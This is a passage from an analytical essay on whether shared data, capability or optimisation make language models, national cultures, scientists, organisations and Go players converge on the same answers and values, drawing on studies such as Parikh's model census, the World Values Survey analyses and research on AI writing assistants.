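The link with capability is less clear. Mainstream models from the large companies gave more conventional answers than small models or models tuned to play characters. But Parikh found no clear overall trend from older to newer releases when comparing models of the same tier from the six main developers. More thinking did seem to matter, since 22 of 25 models that can answer with or without a reasoning step gave more conventional answers with it. They did so even though thinking harder about a question such as which tree to name gives no reason to choose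 oak.

*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) found a clearer increase in agreement between models. It compared the sentences that models picked out of 120 web documents with those that people had highlighted for their own purposes. The smallest models agreed with each other about as much as two readers did. Two models from 2024 agreed 1.4 times as much as two readers, and two from 2026 agreed 4.4 times as much. Newer models also agreed more with readers, but only up to the level at which readers agree with each other, so the models' additional agreement with each other is not explained by agreement with people about which sentences matter.

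### Where does the sameness come from?

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, examined when in training answers become similar. They first compared successive versions of four models on 100 open-ended requests. The answers were already very alike after instruction tuning, and later stages made them only slightly more so.

They then instruction-tuned a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, themselves so that they could control the examples. They included 30 metaphors to teach it the format, but none about the five topics they planned to test. The tuned model still favoured one comparison for each of four topics (time, nostalgia, doubt and language), although none of the examples had used those comparisons.

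Further runs added one example metaphor for each topic. When the example used the comparison the model already favoured most, that comparison rose to between 48% and 92% of answers, depending on the topic. When it used one the model had rarely chosen, that comparison stayed between 1% and 12%. After a single example comparing time to a sandwich, the model still compared time to a river most often, in 48% of its answers. It started to copy such an implausible metaphor only after it had appeared five to seven times.

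Base models, which have had no instruction tuning, showed the same preferences. When Fortier and colleagues began the text with a cheerful offer of help, as a chatbot might, Llama compared time to a river in 87% of its answers. Base models from two other developers, OLMo 3 and Qwen3, called it a thief in 85% and 76%. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. Fortier and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning reveals and amplifies sameness that pretraining has already produced. Their controlled experiments cover only metaphors on five topics and one fairly small model, so the relative effects of pretraining and tuning could be different in commercial systems.

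Parikh's results support them. In the largest model he followed through training, OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of answers that matched the 105 models' favourites rose from 23% in the base model to 54% after instruction tuning, and then only to 57% by the end. Yet when he gave base models a short list of popular answers, they already ranked the overall favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. One exception was "serendipity", which the base version of OLMo never produced in 199 attempts but which was the most common word after instruction tuning.

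If models all pick oak when asked to name a tree, that is homogenisation, since there is no correct tree to discover. Agreement about physics need not have the same cause, because on questions with right answers, discovery and shared data both push models towards the same answer.

### Differences that developers create

Equally capable models are not always alike, so capability alone does not determine what models say. The Chinese company DeepSeek released two models, V3-0324 and V3.2, that share a base. In Parikh's census of 105 models, V3-0324 was fairly conventional, while V3.2 was the third most unusual. On average, V3.2's answers were only about a third as likely to match those of the other models. The difference must come from what DeepSeek did after building the base.

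Developers can also change a model's values deliberately. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. The model's political bias fell, including in situations the training had not covered.

Comparisons of commercial models show both agreement and disagreement. *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings* uses questions that set one value against another, counts each answer as a win for one of them, and fits a separate ranking of values for each model. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* similarly uses forced choices to find which people, companies and countries models favour. It covers models from American and Chinese companies, and Parikh describes their rankings as nearly identical.

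A journalist at The Decoder found an exception when he asked various models to name their favourite person from a list of Mahatma Gandhi and four technology executives. Over ten runs, nearly every model chose Gandhi, but two of xAI's Grok models always chose Elon Musk, who runs xAI. This is only one question, and the result may reflect a bias towards the models' developer more than a wider difference in values.

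Models also differ on broader questionnaires. The investor Tunguz describes a test in which The Economist gave 25 models the World Values Survey. Most favoured self-expression over a focus on basic needs, but their answers were surprisingly far apart. Two of the closest models were Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen 3.6 Flash, from China's Alibaba, so a model's country of origin is a poor guide to its position.

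Trhlik and colleagues found the same when they asked models which countries had better "vibes", more interesting cultures and similar things. Mistral (French), Qwen (Chinese) and Claude (American) all leaned towards countries in the Global South. An earlier study found that GPT-4o-mini, also American, leaned towards the Global North. The wording may explain some of this difference, because the earlier study asked its questions without a task, and all five models that Trhlik and colleagues tested moved towards the North when asked that way.

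Mazeika and colleagues found that most models held similar, left-leaning views on 150 US policies. Models from different countries may be similar because their developers use much of the same text, though differences in later training may produce different models even within one country.

### An experiment that could separate capability from shared data

Researchers could train two families of models on collections of text with almost no overlap, perhaps from different languages and regions. Each family would need its own instruction-tuning examples, written by different people and not by another AI. Both families would include models at several levels of capability. Researchers could then make the key comparison between how much similarity rises with capability when the data is shared and how much it rises when the data is separate. The figures below are invented.

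| | Similarity of two weak models | Similarity of two strong models |
|---|---|---|
| Shared data | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Separate data, if capability causes convergence | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Separate data, if shared data causes convergence | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Researchers would also have to ask each question many times and correct for weak models' inconsistency, or the noise could look like convergence.

Half of this experiment has already been done. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) compared three families of models with different designs, all trained on the same text, and found that their representations became more alike as the models grew. Differences in data therefore can't explain why the smaller models were less alike, and a shared design can't explain why the larger ones were more alike. But a larger model also learns more of what is in its data, including the errors and habits of the people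 who wrote it, so the result fits both explanations. The closest work to the other half is the comparison of image models with language models, which learn from very different material and agree mainly about broad categories.

For values, separate collections of human text would not be enough, because people share many needs and feelings, and two models could learn the same values from different books. Researchers would have to vary the values in the text as well. For example, they could write two collections that describe the same facts, one from the view that promises must always be kept and the other from the view that promises matter only for their results. If more capable models moved towards the same view whichever collection they had learned from, shared data could not easily explain it. If they only became better at learning the view in their own collection, the two groups of models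 would grow further apart in their values as they became more capable.

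## Has globalisation made the world's values more alike?

Human societies offer a rough version of that experiment. They inherited different religions and family customs, and over the past few generations most of them have become richer, better educated and more connected. If any of those changes leads people to the same values, countries' values should have become more alike.

Modernisation theorists predict that the world's values will become more alike. Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels wrote in 1848 that national differences were "daily more and more vanishing" because of commerce and the world market. After the Cold War, some writers expected a universal civilisation built on individual rights. Others, including Max Weber and the political scientist Samuel Huntington, thought inherited culture would persist as countries grew rich. The sociologist Shmuel Eisenstadt argued that countries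 could adopt the same institutions and run them in their own ways. *Is modernization widening cultural differences?* (Talhelm, 2026) gives the example of Japanese universities, which have laboratories, PhD students and tenure as American ones do, but hire their own graduates more often and tie pay more closely to seniority.

### Forty years of the World Values Survey

The World Values Survey has asked people about politics, religion, family and morality in seven waves since 1981, each with a new sample meant to represent each country's adults. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) analysed answers from 406,185 people in the 76 countries that had taken part at least twice, using the 40 questions about values that every wave had included. To see whether countries were diverging, they put all the answers on a scale from 0 to 1, worked out each country's average, and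 checked whether the standard deviation of those averages rose from wave to wave.

The standard deviation rose for 27 of the 40 questions, with the largest increases on questions about individual freedom and obedience. Between the first wave and the last, it grew by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% for prostitution, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for whether children should learn obedience.

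The typical change was much smaller. Across all 40 questions, the standard deviation rose by about 0.004 per wave, or roughly 0.02 over the whole period. Jackson and Medvedev's article reports a median correlation of 0.28 between time and variation, which Talhelm seems to have misread in saying that variation rose 28%.

The survey also added countries over the years, and a more varied sample could be mistaken for divergence. Jackson and Medvedev therefore checked 33 countries with data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. These countries were further from the world's median values in both later decades than in the 1990s, but the distance did not change significantly between the 2000s and the 2010s. So the divergence is probably real, at least for these 40 questions, but it has slowed. The survey data in Talhelm's March 2026 article end in 2022.

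Wealth was the only national characteristic that predicted how unusual a country's values were. Richer countries' values were further from the median, while a country's score on an index of globalisation made no clear difference. The link with wealth was clear in Europe but not in Asia or Africa. Canada and Hong Kong both went from about $25,000 per person in 2000 to about $50,000 in 2020. On the 0 to 1 scale, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap grew by half.

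Countries with similar incomes still tend to have similar values, but geography matters more than it used to. The standardised association between geographic proximity and similar values rose from 0.16 in the first wave, which had only 11 usable countries, to 0.35 in the seventh. Jackson and Medvedev conclude that values have converged within regions while diverging across the world. Earlier research found the same pattern within Europe, where the values of European Union member states became more alike between 1992 and 2011 and grew apart from those of European countries outside the union.

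Contact between countries may be part of the reason. *Cross-national interaction and cultural similarity* (Bonikowski, 2010) compared 19 countries over ten years, looking at ties such as trade, phone calls and military alliances. Talhelm cites it as evidence that interaction makes countries more alike. But countries also trade and ally with those they already resemble, so it is hard to tell how much of the similarity comes from contact.

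### Why might wealth widen differences?

Talhelm suggests that people sometimes use the resources modernisation gives them to pursue what they already valued. Modernisation can therefore help one society pursue independence and another pursue family loyalty.

He tests this within China, where growing rice once required villages to share irrigation and labour, while growing wheat did not. Rice regions are still more collectivist by measures such as how many people live in three-generation households. Between 1982 and 2020, China's output per person rose from about $100 to $10,000. If growth erased old differences, the link between rice farming and collectivism should have weakened. Instead, the correlation across provinces rose from 0.18 to 0.38, even though the rice provinces had grown slightly faster.

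China has only about 30 provinces, so a change of that size could easily be due to chance. The data are better evidence that the difference survived than that it grew. Talhelm doesn't expect the seed model to apply everywhere. Birth rates fall almost everywhere as countries develop, and he thinks behaviour that depends directly on money, such as living alone, will converge more than attitudes will.

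### Moving the same way without getting closer

An older and very influential study seems to support the modernisation theorists. *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values* (Inglehart and Baker, 2000) used three waves of the same survey, covering 65 societies and 75% of the world's population. It found that economic development went with a shift away from absolute norms and values, but that distinctive cultural traditions persisted. According to Talhelm, Inglehart thought societies were moving in a common direction on "parallel trajectories", and he did not expect a homogeneous world culture in the foreseeable future.

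Two countries' values can move in the same direction without becoming more alike. Suppose that 50% of people in a rich country and 20% in a poor one think divorce is acceptable, and that both figures rise over the next generation. If the rich country's figure rises more, the gap widens.

| | Rich country | Poor country | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both change at the same speed | 50% → 70% | 20% → 40% | 30 points | 30 points |
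| The rich country changes faster | 50% → 80% | 20% → 30% | 30 points | 50 points |
| The poor country changes faster | 50% → 60% | 20% → 50% | 30 points | 10 points |

A researcher who looked only at the direction of change would report the same thing in all three rows.

Real studies have found all three. Beugelsdijk, Maseland and van Hoorn's *Are Scores on Hofstede's Dimensions of National Culture Stable over Time?* found that societies had become more individualist and less accepting of hierarchy, but that the distances between countries had generally stayed the same. The review *Cultures and Persons* describes Christian Welzel's finding that values favouring personal freedom rose in almost every nation, fastest in knowledge economies and slowest in traditional ones. This pattern matches the second row and most of what Jackson and Medvedev found.

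Kaasa and Minkov's *Are the World's National Cultures Becoming More Similar?* (2020) compared the same 18 countries in 1995–1998 and 2010–2014, and found an overall shift towards traits typical of rich Western countries. Countries converged on the qualities that parents want in children, diverged on moral questions such as abortion and divorce, and stayed equally far apart on the importance of things like work and friends. This partly conflicts with Jackson and Medvedev's finding that countries diverged on how much they value obedience in children. Jackson and Medvedev covered more countries and started in 1981, which may explain the difference.

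Countries can also become more alike while moving in opposite directions. In Hong Kong, the share of people who thought children should learn responsibility rose from 19% to 52% between 2000 and 2021, while in Canada it fell from 53% to 47%. Talhelm cites these figures as evidence of divergence, but the gap between the two places shrank from 34 points to 5.

Some of the divergence could be temporary. If almost every country starts near the bottom of a scale, their averages must be close. The averages spread out when some countries move up, and would come together again if the rest followed, just as a group correcting a shared error disagrees until everyone has corrected it. The recent slowdown is compatible with this, but delay can't explain countries that moved the other way, such as Pakistan, where the share of people who wanted children to learn obedience went up.

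### Countries and the people in them

A country's average can change a lot while its people agree with foreigners about as often as before. The first two rows of this table are Jackson and Medvedev's figures for the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child. The other rows are calculated from those figures.

| | First survey | Latest survey |
|---|---|---|
| Australians who named obedience | 39% | 18% |
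| Pakistanis who named obedience | 32% | 49% |
| Chance that two Australians agree | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Chance that two Pakistanis agree | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Chance that an Australian and a Pakistani agree | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Chance that any two people agree, with equal numbers from each country | 0.54 | 0.55 |

The gap between Australia and Pakistan grew from 7 points to 31, yet an Australian and a Pakistani agree nearly as often as before. The main change is that Australians now agree with each other much more. When individuals are compared instead of countries, views on this question converged very slightly. Jackson and Medvedev's result therefore concerns differences between nations, and doesn't show that the views of the world's people have become more spread out.

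They did look at how much people within each country disagree, and found no general trend, with disagreement growing in some countries and falling in others. They also found that countries whose citizens agree more tend to differ more from the rest of the world. Swedes and Norwegians largely agree that divorce and abortion are justifiable, while people in China and Ghana have come to agree on other values. In India and South Africa, people disagree more, and the national averages are closer to those of other countries.

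Development may reduce differences between groups in the same country. Minkov, Kaasa and Welzel (2021), in *Economic Development and Modernization in Africa Homogenize National Cultures*, compared 85 ethnic and language groups and found that groups within a country were more alike in more developed countries. Shared schools, cities and media could all contribute. By contrast, Talhelm cites a survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries in which men and women differed more in richer countries (r = 0.67) in traits such as patience and willingness to take risks.

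Jackson and Medvedev note that people often prefer national or regional media to foreign media, even where nobody restricts their choice. People with access to the same films and programmes may therefore still choose different ones.

Access can also make countries more alike while making the people within each country less alike. If everyone in one country eats rice and everyone in another eats bread, any two people from the same country eat the same food. If trade then leads half the people in each country to switch, both countries have the same mix of diets, but two people picked at random from the same country eat the same food only half the time.

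### How copying can leave regions different

In *The Dissemination of Culture* (1997), the political scientist Robert Axelrod used a simple model to show that people who only ever copy their neighbours don't necessarily all end up the same. He assumed that people are more likely to adopt something from a neighbour who already resembles them.

Each place in the model has a fixed location and a culture, which is a list of features such as language, religion and food. Each feature can take several values, called traits. The model then repeats these steps:

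1. Pick a place and one of its neighbours at random.
2. Let them interact with a probability equal to the share of features on which they match.
3. If they interact, the first place copies one trait on which they differ.

Here are four villages in a row, with letters for the traits.

| Village | Language, religion, food at the start | One possible end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, A, A | A, A, A |
| 2 | A, A, B | A, A, A |
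| 3 | B, B, B | B, B, B |
| 4 | B, C, B | B, B, B |

Village 2 matches village 1 on two features out of three, so when the model picks them, they interact two thirds of the time. Village 2 matches village 3 only on food, so those two interact one third of the time. If village 2 adopts village 1's food, it will have nothing in common with village 3, and they will never interact again. Once village 4 adopts village 3's religion, nothing more can change.

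Every step made two neighbours more alike, and four cultures became two. But villages 2 and 3 started with the same food and ended with nothing in common. The model can therefore produce the pattern Jackson and Medvedev found, with convergence inside regions and growing differences between them. It doesn't show that the real pattern arose this way.

With different luck, the same four villages could have ended up with one culture. The model always reaches a state in which nothing can change, and *Axelrod's model of dissemination of culture* explains that the chance of reaching any particular one depends on the starting conditions. The outcome also depends on the number of possible traits. With five features, two random neighbours have nothing in common 3% of the time if each feature has two possible traits, and 59% of the time if each has ten, in which case many neighbours cannot influence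 each other at the start. Lanchier (2012), in *The Axelrod model for the dissemination of culture revisited*, proved that for places along a line, two features with two traits each lead towards a single culture, while a large enough number of traits leaves many small ones.

Occasional random changes can break down these borders. If village 3 happened to adopt A for its food, it would match village 2 on one feature, and the two could start copying each other again. *Local Convergence and Global Diversity* (Flache and Macy, 2011) reports that such changes make diversity in Axelrod's model collapse. Diversity is much more robust if each place responds to its similar neighbours as a group instead of copying one at a time, because the group can bring a place that deviates back into line. The paper concludes that differences between cultures may last because groups discourage experiments, not because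 they keep inventing new things. None of these models includes arguments or evidence, so places in them can agree completely without having learned anything.

### Do the world's elites share one culture?

Robin Hanson thinks national averages miss the people with the most influence. In a passage that readers discuss on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he argues that hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures gave way to a few hundred national ones, and then "a single dominant elite world monoculture".

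Hanson's evidence is mostly about policy. In *The World Forager Elite*, on Overcoming Bias, he points out that most countries regulate aircraft, radio spectrum and human cloning in similar ways, and that most suddenly adopted lockdowns and masks early in the COVID-19 pandemic. He thinks elites around the world talk until they reach a consensus, and regulators then follow it because they would get more blame for failing alone than for failing with everyone else. If so, their agreement is homogenisation, and a hundred governments with the same policy provide little more evidence that the policy is right than one government would.

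Similar policies can also arise without officials having the same final values. A reader replies that regulators in many industries gradually adopt the same best practices. Hanson adds that a few countries usually develop a technology first and set rules that cautious regulators elsewhere later copy.

On The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, Hanson also argues that elites welcome variety in food, clothes and holidays but not in fundamental values about gender, family or religion. Jackson and Medvedev found some of the sharpest divergence between countries on closely related questions, such as divorce, abortion and homosexuality. If elites everywhere agree about these, their views in many countries must have moved away from those of their compatriots.

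The closest data are about managers. *Generational Shifts in Managerial Values* (van Hoorn, 2017) compared generations of managers in 32 mostly European countries, using answers from 68,708 people between 2002 and 2012. From older to younger generations, national differences shrank on some kinds of values, grew on others and stayed the same on the rest. This counts against a general merging of business cultures, but most managers are not part of a global elite, and the sample leaves out China, India and the United States. The values of a small group who studied abroad and meet at the same conferences could have converged without affecting these figures.

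Research on education gives Hanson more support. Jackson and Medvedev cite a 2023 analysis by Cindel White and Michael Muthukrishna, which found that more educated people around the world were culturally closer to Americans. Education might spread Western values, or people who already hold such values might stay in education longer. Either way, people can be somewhat closer to Americans without sharing a single culture.

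Even if elites are unusually alike now, they may not stay that way. One of Hanson's readers argues that elites were also very alike in the late nineteenth century, before the upheavals of the twentieth. Another thinks the rise of China and the splitting of the internet are already reversing the trend. Hanson replies that such trends fluctuate but that the direction over centuries is clear.

A direct test would be to ask people in many countries the same questions about values, then compare those who have foreign degrees, employers or colleagues with those who don't. If Hanson is right, national averages should be much closer together among people with these foreign ties, and should have been getting closer for decades.

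## When does optimisation make people think alike?

Elites who talk to each other may come to share the same opinions. People can also come to think alike without any contact, because they are trying to solve the same problem. Optimisation means searching for the option that best achieves a goal. Whether it leads people to the same option depends on how many good options there are and how people search for them.

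### One peak or two

Suppose nine bakers each start with their oven at a different setting. Every day, each baker tries the settings on either side and moves to the better one, stopping when neither makes better bread. The table shows the bread's scores for two kinds of oven.

| Setting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oven with one peak | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
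| Oven with two peaks | 3 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 6 |

With the first oven, all nine bakers end at setting 6, even if they never meet. With the second, the five who start at settings 1 to 5 end at 3, and the other four end at 8. In a large group spread evenly over the nine settings, the chance that two bakers use the same one starts at 0.11. It rises to 1 with the first oven but only to 0.51 with the second.

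If the bakers could test settings up to five steps away, they would all find setting 8, so better search can turn partial agreement into full agreement. But if both peaks scored 9, the bakers would stay divided even with perfect search, because nobody at either peak would have a reason to move.

The scores also apply only if everyone wants the same bread. Bakers who wanted different kinds would have different peaks, and the better they searched, the more reliably they would end up at those different peaks. Optimisation can therefore lead people who share a goal to choose the same means, but it doesn't make people share a goal.

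### Copying too early

Suppose three bakers have the two-peaked oven and start at settings 1, 2 and 6. After one day they have moved to 2, 3 and 7, where the bread scores 5, 8 and 7. If they compare loaves that evening and copy the best, all three will be stuck at setting 3. If they wait one more day before comparing, the third baker will reach setting 8, which scores 9, and the other two will copy that setting and make the best bread too.

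In 2007, David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated 100 people working on a problem with many solutions that no small change could improve. Each person copied a contact who had a better solution or, if no contact had one, tried a small change to their own. People in networks that spread information quickly did better at first, because good solutions soon reached everyone. In the long run they settled on worse solutions than people in slower networks, because they had stopped searching in different places.

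Experiments with people have had more mixed results. According to an abstract on the research page *collective cognition*, people who influence each other while solving problems find better solutions on average than people who work alone, but their best solutions are worse. When members influenced each other only intermittently, groups kept the benefits. But in a 2012 experiment by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, in which groups of 16 searched a map for hidden oil, the well-connected groups did better even though the problem had many peaks.

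One reason for the conflict may be that contact spreads both information and theories, and affects their variety differently. Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015), in *Facts and Figuring*, varied who could communicate with whom in groups of 16. In tightly clustered networks, people gathered more varied information but came up with less varied theories to explain it. The effect of contact also depends on whether people copy or collaborate. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) adds collaboration to a model of this type, letting people combine their perspectives to find solutions none could reach alone. Poorly connected networks did better when people mostly copied, and well-connected ones when they mostly collaborated. Well-connected groups could get the benefits of both by collaborating first and copying later.

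### Scientists who settle too soon

Honest sharing of evidence, like copying, can make a group stop searching too early. The philosopher Zollman showed this in 2007 in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*. He imagined four medical researchers with an old treatment they understand well and a new one that may be better or worse. Each researcher works on whichever treatment they think is better, and only work on the new one produces evidence about it.

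Suppose the new treatment is better, but the two researchers who try it, C and D, both get slightly disappointing results. Each result is 1.5 times as likely if the new treatment is worse.

| Researcher | Credence that the new treatment is better, at the start | After seeing both results |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 |

All four credences are now below 0.5, so nobody tries the new treatment again or discovers the mistake. If D had seen only her own result, her credence would have stayed at about 0.56, and she would have run another experiment that might have corrected the mistake. Everyone updates by Bayes' rule on true information, but the group still fails because its members' beliefs determine what evidence it collects.

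Zollman then simulated groups of up to about ten researchers in three kinds of network. In a cycle, each researcher sees the results of two neighbours. A wheel is a cycle with one member who is connected to everyone, and in a complete network everyone sees everyone's results. The cycle was the most likely to reach the truth and the complete network the least likely, but the complete network was much faster. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) describes a 2010 paper in which Zollman found that stubbornness can help in the same way. Researchers who start with more extreme beliefs take longer to persuade, so some of them keep testing the unpopular option.

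Rosenstock and her colleagues also showed that the result holds only under narrow conditions. In Zollman's simulations, the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. With a difference that small, the better treatment will look worse in nearly half of all batches of 1,000 trials. If the new treatment worked 55% of the time, this would happen in fewer than one batch in 1,000. Rosenstock's team varied the success rate, the number of trials and the size of the group, running at least 10,000 simulations for each combination. Limiting communication helped only when there were few researchers, little data in each round and a small difference between the treatments. On easier problems, it only slowed the researchers down.

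*Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022) used records of real people's changing contacts to simulate a more lifelike network. Groups settled on the wrong answer in only a few cases, all in complete networks with harder problems. Researchers may therefore agree too early when an effect is barely detectable, but these models give little reason to distrust scientific consensus on questions with plenty of data.

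The researchers in these models want only to be right. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2023) adds a preference for doing what their neighbours do. This preference generally made groups worse at reaching an accurate consensus. It could also leave them permanently split, since researchers in different parts of a network may conform to different neighbours.

### Seeing other people's estimates

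Jan Lorenz and colleagues tested social influence on simpler questions in a 2011 experiment with 144 Swiss students. The students estimated facts such as the length of Switzerland's border with Italy, answering each question five times. Between rounds, some saw no other estimates, some saw the average of their group's estimates, and some saw all of them. Students who saw other people's estimates gave increasingly similar answers and became more confident, but their collective estimate did not become significantly more accurate.

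The group converged without a matching gain in its knowledge, but the individuals may still have become more accurate. If three people estimate a quantity as 70, 110 and 150 when the true value is 100, their average is 110 and their typical error (the root mean square) is about 34. If all three adopt the average, the group's estimate is still 110, but each person is wrong by only 10. The psychologist Simon Farrell made this point in a reply to Lorenz and colleagues, whose data showed that individuals had improved.

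Whether the group's estimate improves depends partly on who influences whom. *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (Mossel and Tamuz, 2014) analyses a standard model in which people repeatedly replace their opinion with an average of their own and their contacts' opinions. In any connected group, this ends in agreement. The final opinion is a weighted average of the starting ones, with weights that depend only on the network. It is most likely to be right when everyone has equal weight.

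For example, suppose five people answer a yes/no question and each is independently right 60% of the time. If all five are connected to each other, each has a weight of 20%, and the group is right 68% of the time. If four of them are connected only to the fifth, the fifth has a weight of 38%, and the group is right 64% of the time. Both groups agree completely in the end, but the second makes worse use of what its members knew.

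In this model, a group with equal weights ends at its starting average, so talking can't improve the collective estimate. Real groups can do better, because people who know more may change their estimates less. In a 2017 experiment with more than 1,300 people, Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola found that collective estimates became more accurate in networks where everyone had the same number of contacts. In networks with one central person, the result depended on whether that person's estimate was good. Social influence therefore doesn't always undermine the wisdom of crowds, although people sometimes conclude that it does from Lorenz and colleagues' experiment.

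### Why organisations copy each other

Organisations also become alike, and the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983) that efficiency is often not the reason. They described three pressures:

- *Coercive* pressure comes from governments, funders and others on whom an organisation depends. A charity may adopt a particular accounting system because its main donor requires it.
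- *Mimetic* pressure comes from uncertainty. Managers who don't know what works copy organisations that seem successful.
- *Normative* pressure comes from the professions. People who trained at the same universities and belong to the same associations bring the same ideas to every employer.

None of the three pressures necessarily favours practices that work better. Imitation comes closest to doing so when managers copy an organisation that really is better, and copy the part that makes it better. Professional training does so when good evidence supports what it teaches, and legal requirements do so when lawmakers chose well. But each pressure is just as strong when these conditions fail, and organisations may still gain from conforming, because similar organisations find it easier to deal with each other, recruit staff and look respectable.

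DiMaggio and Powell distinguished all three from market competition, which can make firms alike by driving out those that perform badly. Competition resembles the bakers' search, although the surviving firms may have found only a local peak. If a hundred hospitals use the same procedure, their agreement is good evidence of its effectiveness only if hospitals that used something else had worse results and switched because of those results.

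### Writing with the same assistant

AI assistants are another shared influence, because millions of people can consult the same model without knowing that others received similar advice. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, some could request one story idea from OpenAI's GPT-4, and some could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing that some writers had access to AI.

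| Compared with writing alone | One AI idea available | Up to five available |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty rating | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness rating (such as how publishable the story was) | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to other stories in the same group, on a 100-point scale | +0.87 | +0.72 |

The AI ideas made each story seem more original to readers but made the stories more alike. The increase in similarity was small in absolute terms but equal to about a tenth of the range among people who wrote alone. Writers who scored low on a creativity test gained most, and with five AI ideas they did about as well as the high scorers. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer does better by using AI but readers as a whole get less variety.

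Later studies found similar effects in other tasks. In 2025, Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch re-analysed five brainstorming experiments and found that ideas from people using ChatGPT were less varied in 37 of 45 comparisons. When the task was to invent a toy from a brick and a fan, nine ChatGPT users independently named theirs "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Also in 2025, Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about their own culture. AI suggestions made the two groups' writing more alike, mainly by moving the Indian participants' writing towards American styles.

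These tasks have no single best answer, so the agreement can't come from people discovering one. People probably agree because the models give them such similar suggestions. People who received more varied suggestions might not converge at all.

Assistants can influence opinions as well as style. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an assistant designed to favour one side. The writing of those who had the assistant moved towards its view, and so did the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. In later experiments, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues found the same effect on issues such as the death penalty, even when they warned people that the assistant was biased.

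These experiments measured changes in average opinion, not in the spread of opinions. An assistant narrows that spread only if it moves people with opposite views towards a common point. If each political side chose an assistant that reflected its views, the same influence could push the sides further apart.

### What superhuman AI did to Go

The board game Go gives a longer record of how people respond to an AI that plays better than any of them. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, each trying to surround more of it than the other. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and in February 2017 Leela became the first publicly available program of this kind that professionals could learn from.

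Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate how each move changed the player's chance of winning. The quality of play had changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after superhuman AI arrived. Players also departed from previously recorded games after fewer moves. Their play improved even when Shin and colleagues excluded every move that matched the program's first choice, so they weren't just memorising the AI's moves.

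New choices are not necessarily varied, however. Suppose 100 players used 20 openings equally often, then all switched to the same new one. Every game would start in a new way, but the chance that two players chose the same opening would rise from 0.05 to 1.

*The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) found a milder version of this in nearly 70,000 professional games. The study looked at the first eight moves in a corner of the board, where players rely on standard patterns. The four most common patterns together made up 8% to 13% of play for about 15 years, then as much as 37% after AI arrived. The chance that two corner sequences from the same year would match rose from about 0.5% to 5%. One pattern that professionals had almost never played reached a share of 18.7%.

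The best players converged most. By 2021, the ten most common patterns made up 66.8% of those played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those played by the bottom tenth. Before AI arrived, patterns were about equally concentrated in the two groups. So among professionals, greater skill did not bring agreement until they all had the same very accurate guide. Choi and colleagues suggest that the best players are better able to learn from a program that recommends moves without explaining them.

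Their agreement probably reflects real discoveries as well as copying, since the new patterns give the two players more equal chances, as standard patterns are meant to. This agreement is limited to the part of the game that players can prepare. Professionals now spend less time on the standard patterns and more on the later stages, where games soon diverge. By move 21, 99% of the games in Shin and colleagues' data had reached a sequence that nobody had played before.

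*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) found that AI slightly widened players' choice of opening moves. The study covered the first two moves on the whole board in 118,348 games played since 1600. Variety in these moves reached a low point in 2012, before superhuman AI existed, and rose moderately when it arrived. The mix of openings changed unusually fast in 2018 but soon returned to its usual pace of change. These results are compatible with the greater concentration in the corners, because players can vary where they place their first stones and still follow the same patterns afterwards.

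Go's history also fits the network models fairly well. After the Second World War, openings were most varied when professionals formed many small communities, and became less varied as these merged into a few large ones. The rules and other things also changed over those decades, so the merging may not be the cause.

Beheim points out that newer Go programs learned without any human games, yet still favour many of the openings that people developed over centuries. The chess program AlphaZero, which also taught itself, settled on many common human openings in roughly the same proportions. Shared data can't explain this agreement, so it is good evidence of independent discovery. However, the evidence comes from games in which both sides had the same goal and every result showed who had won.
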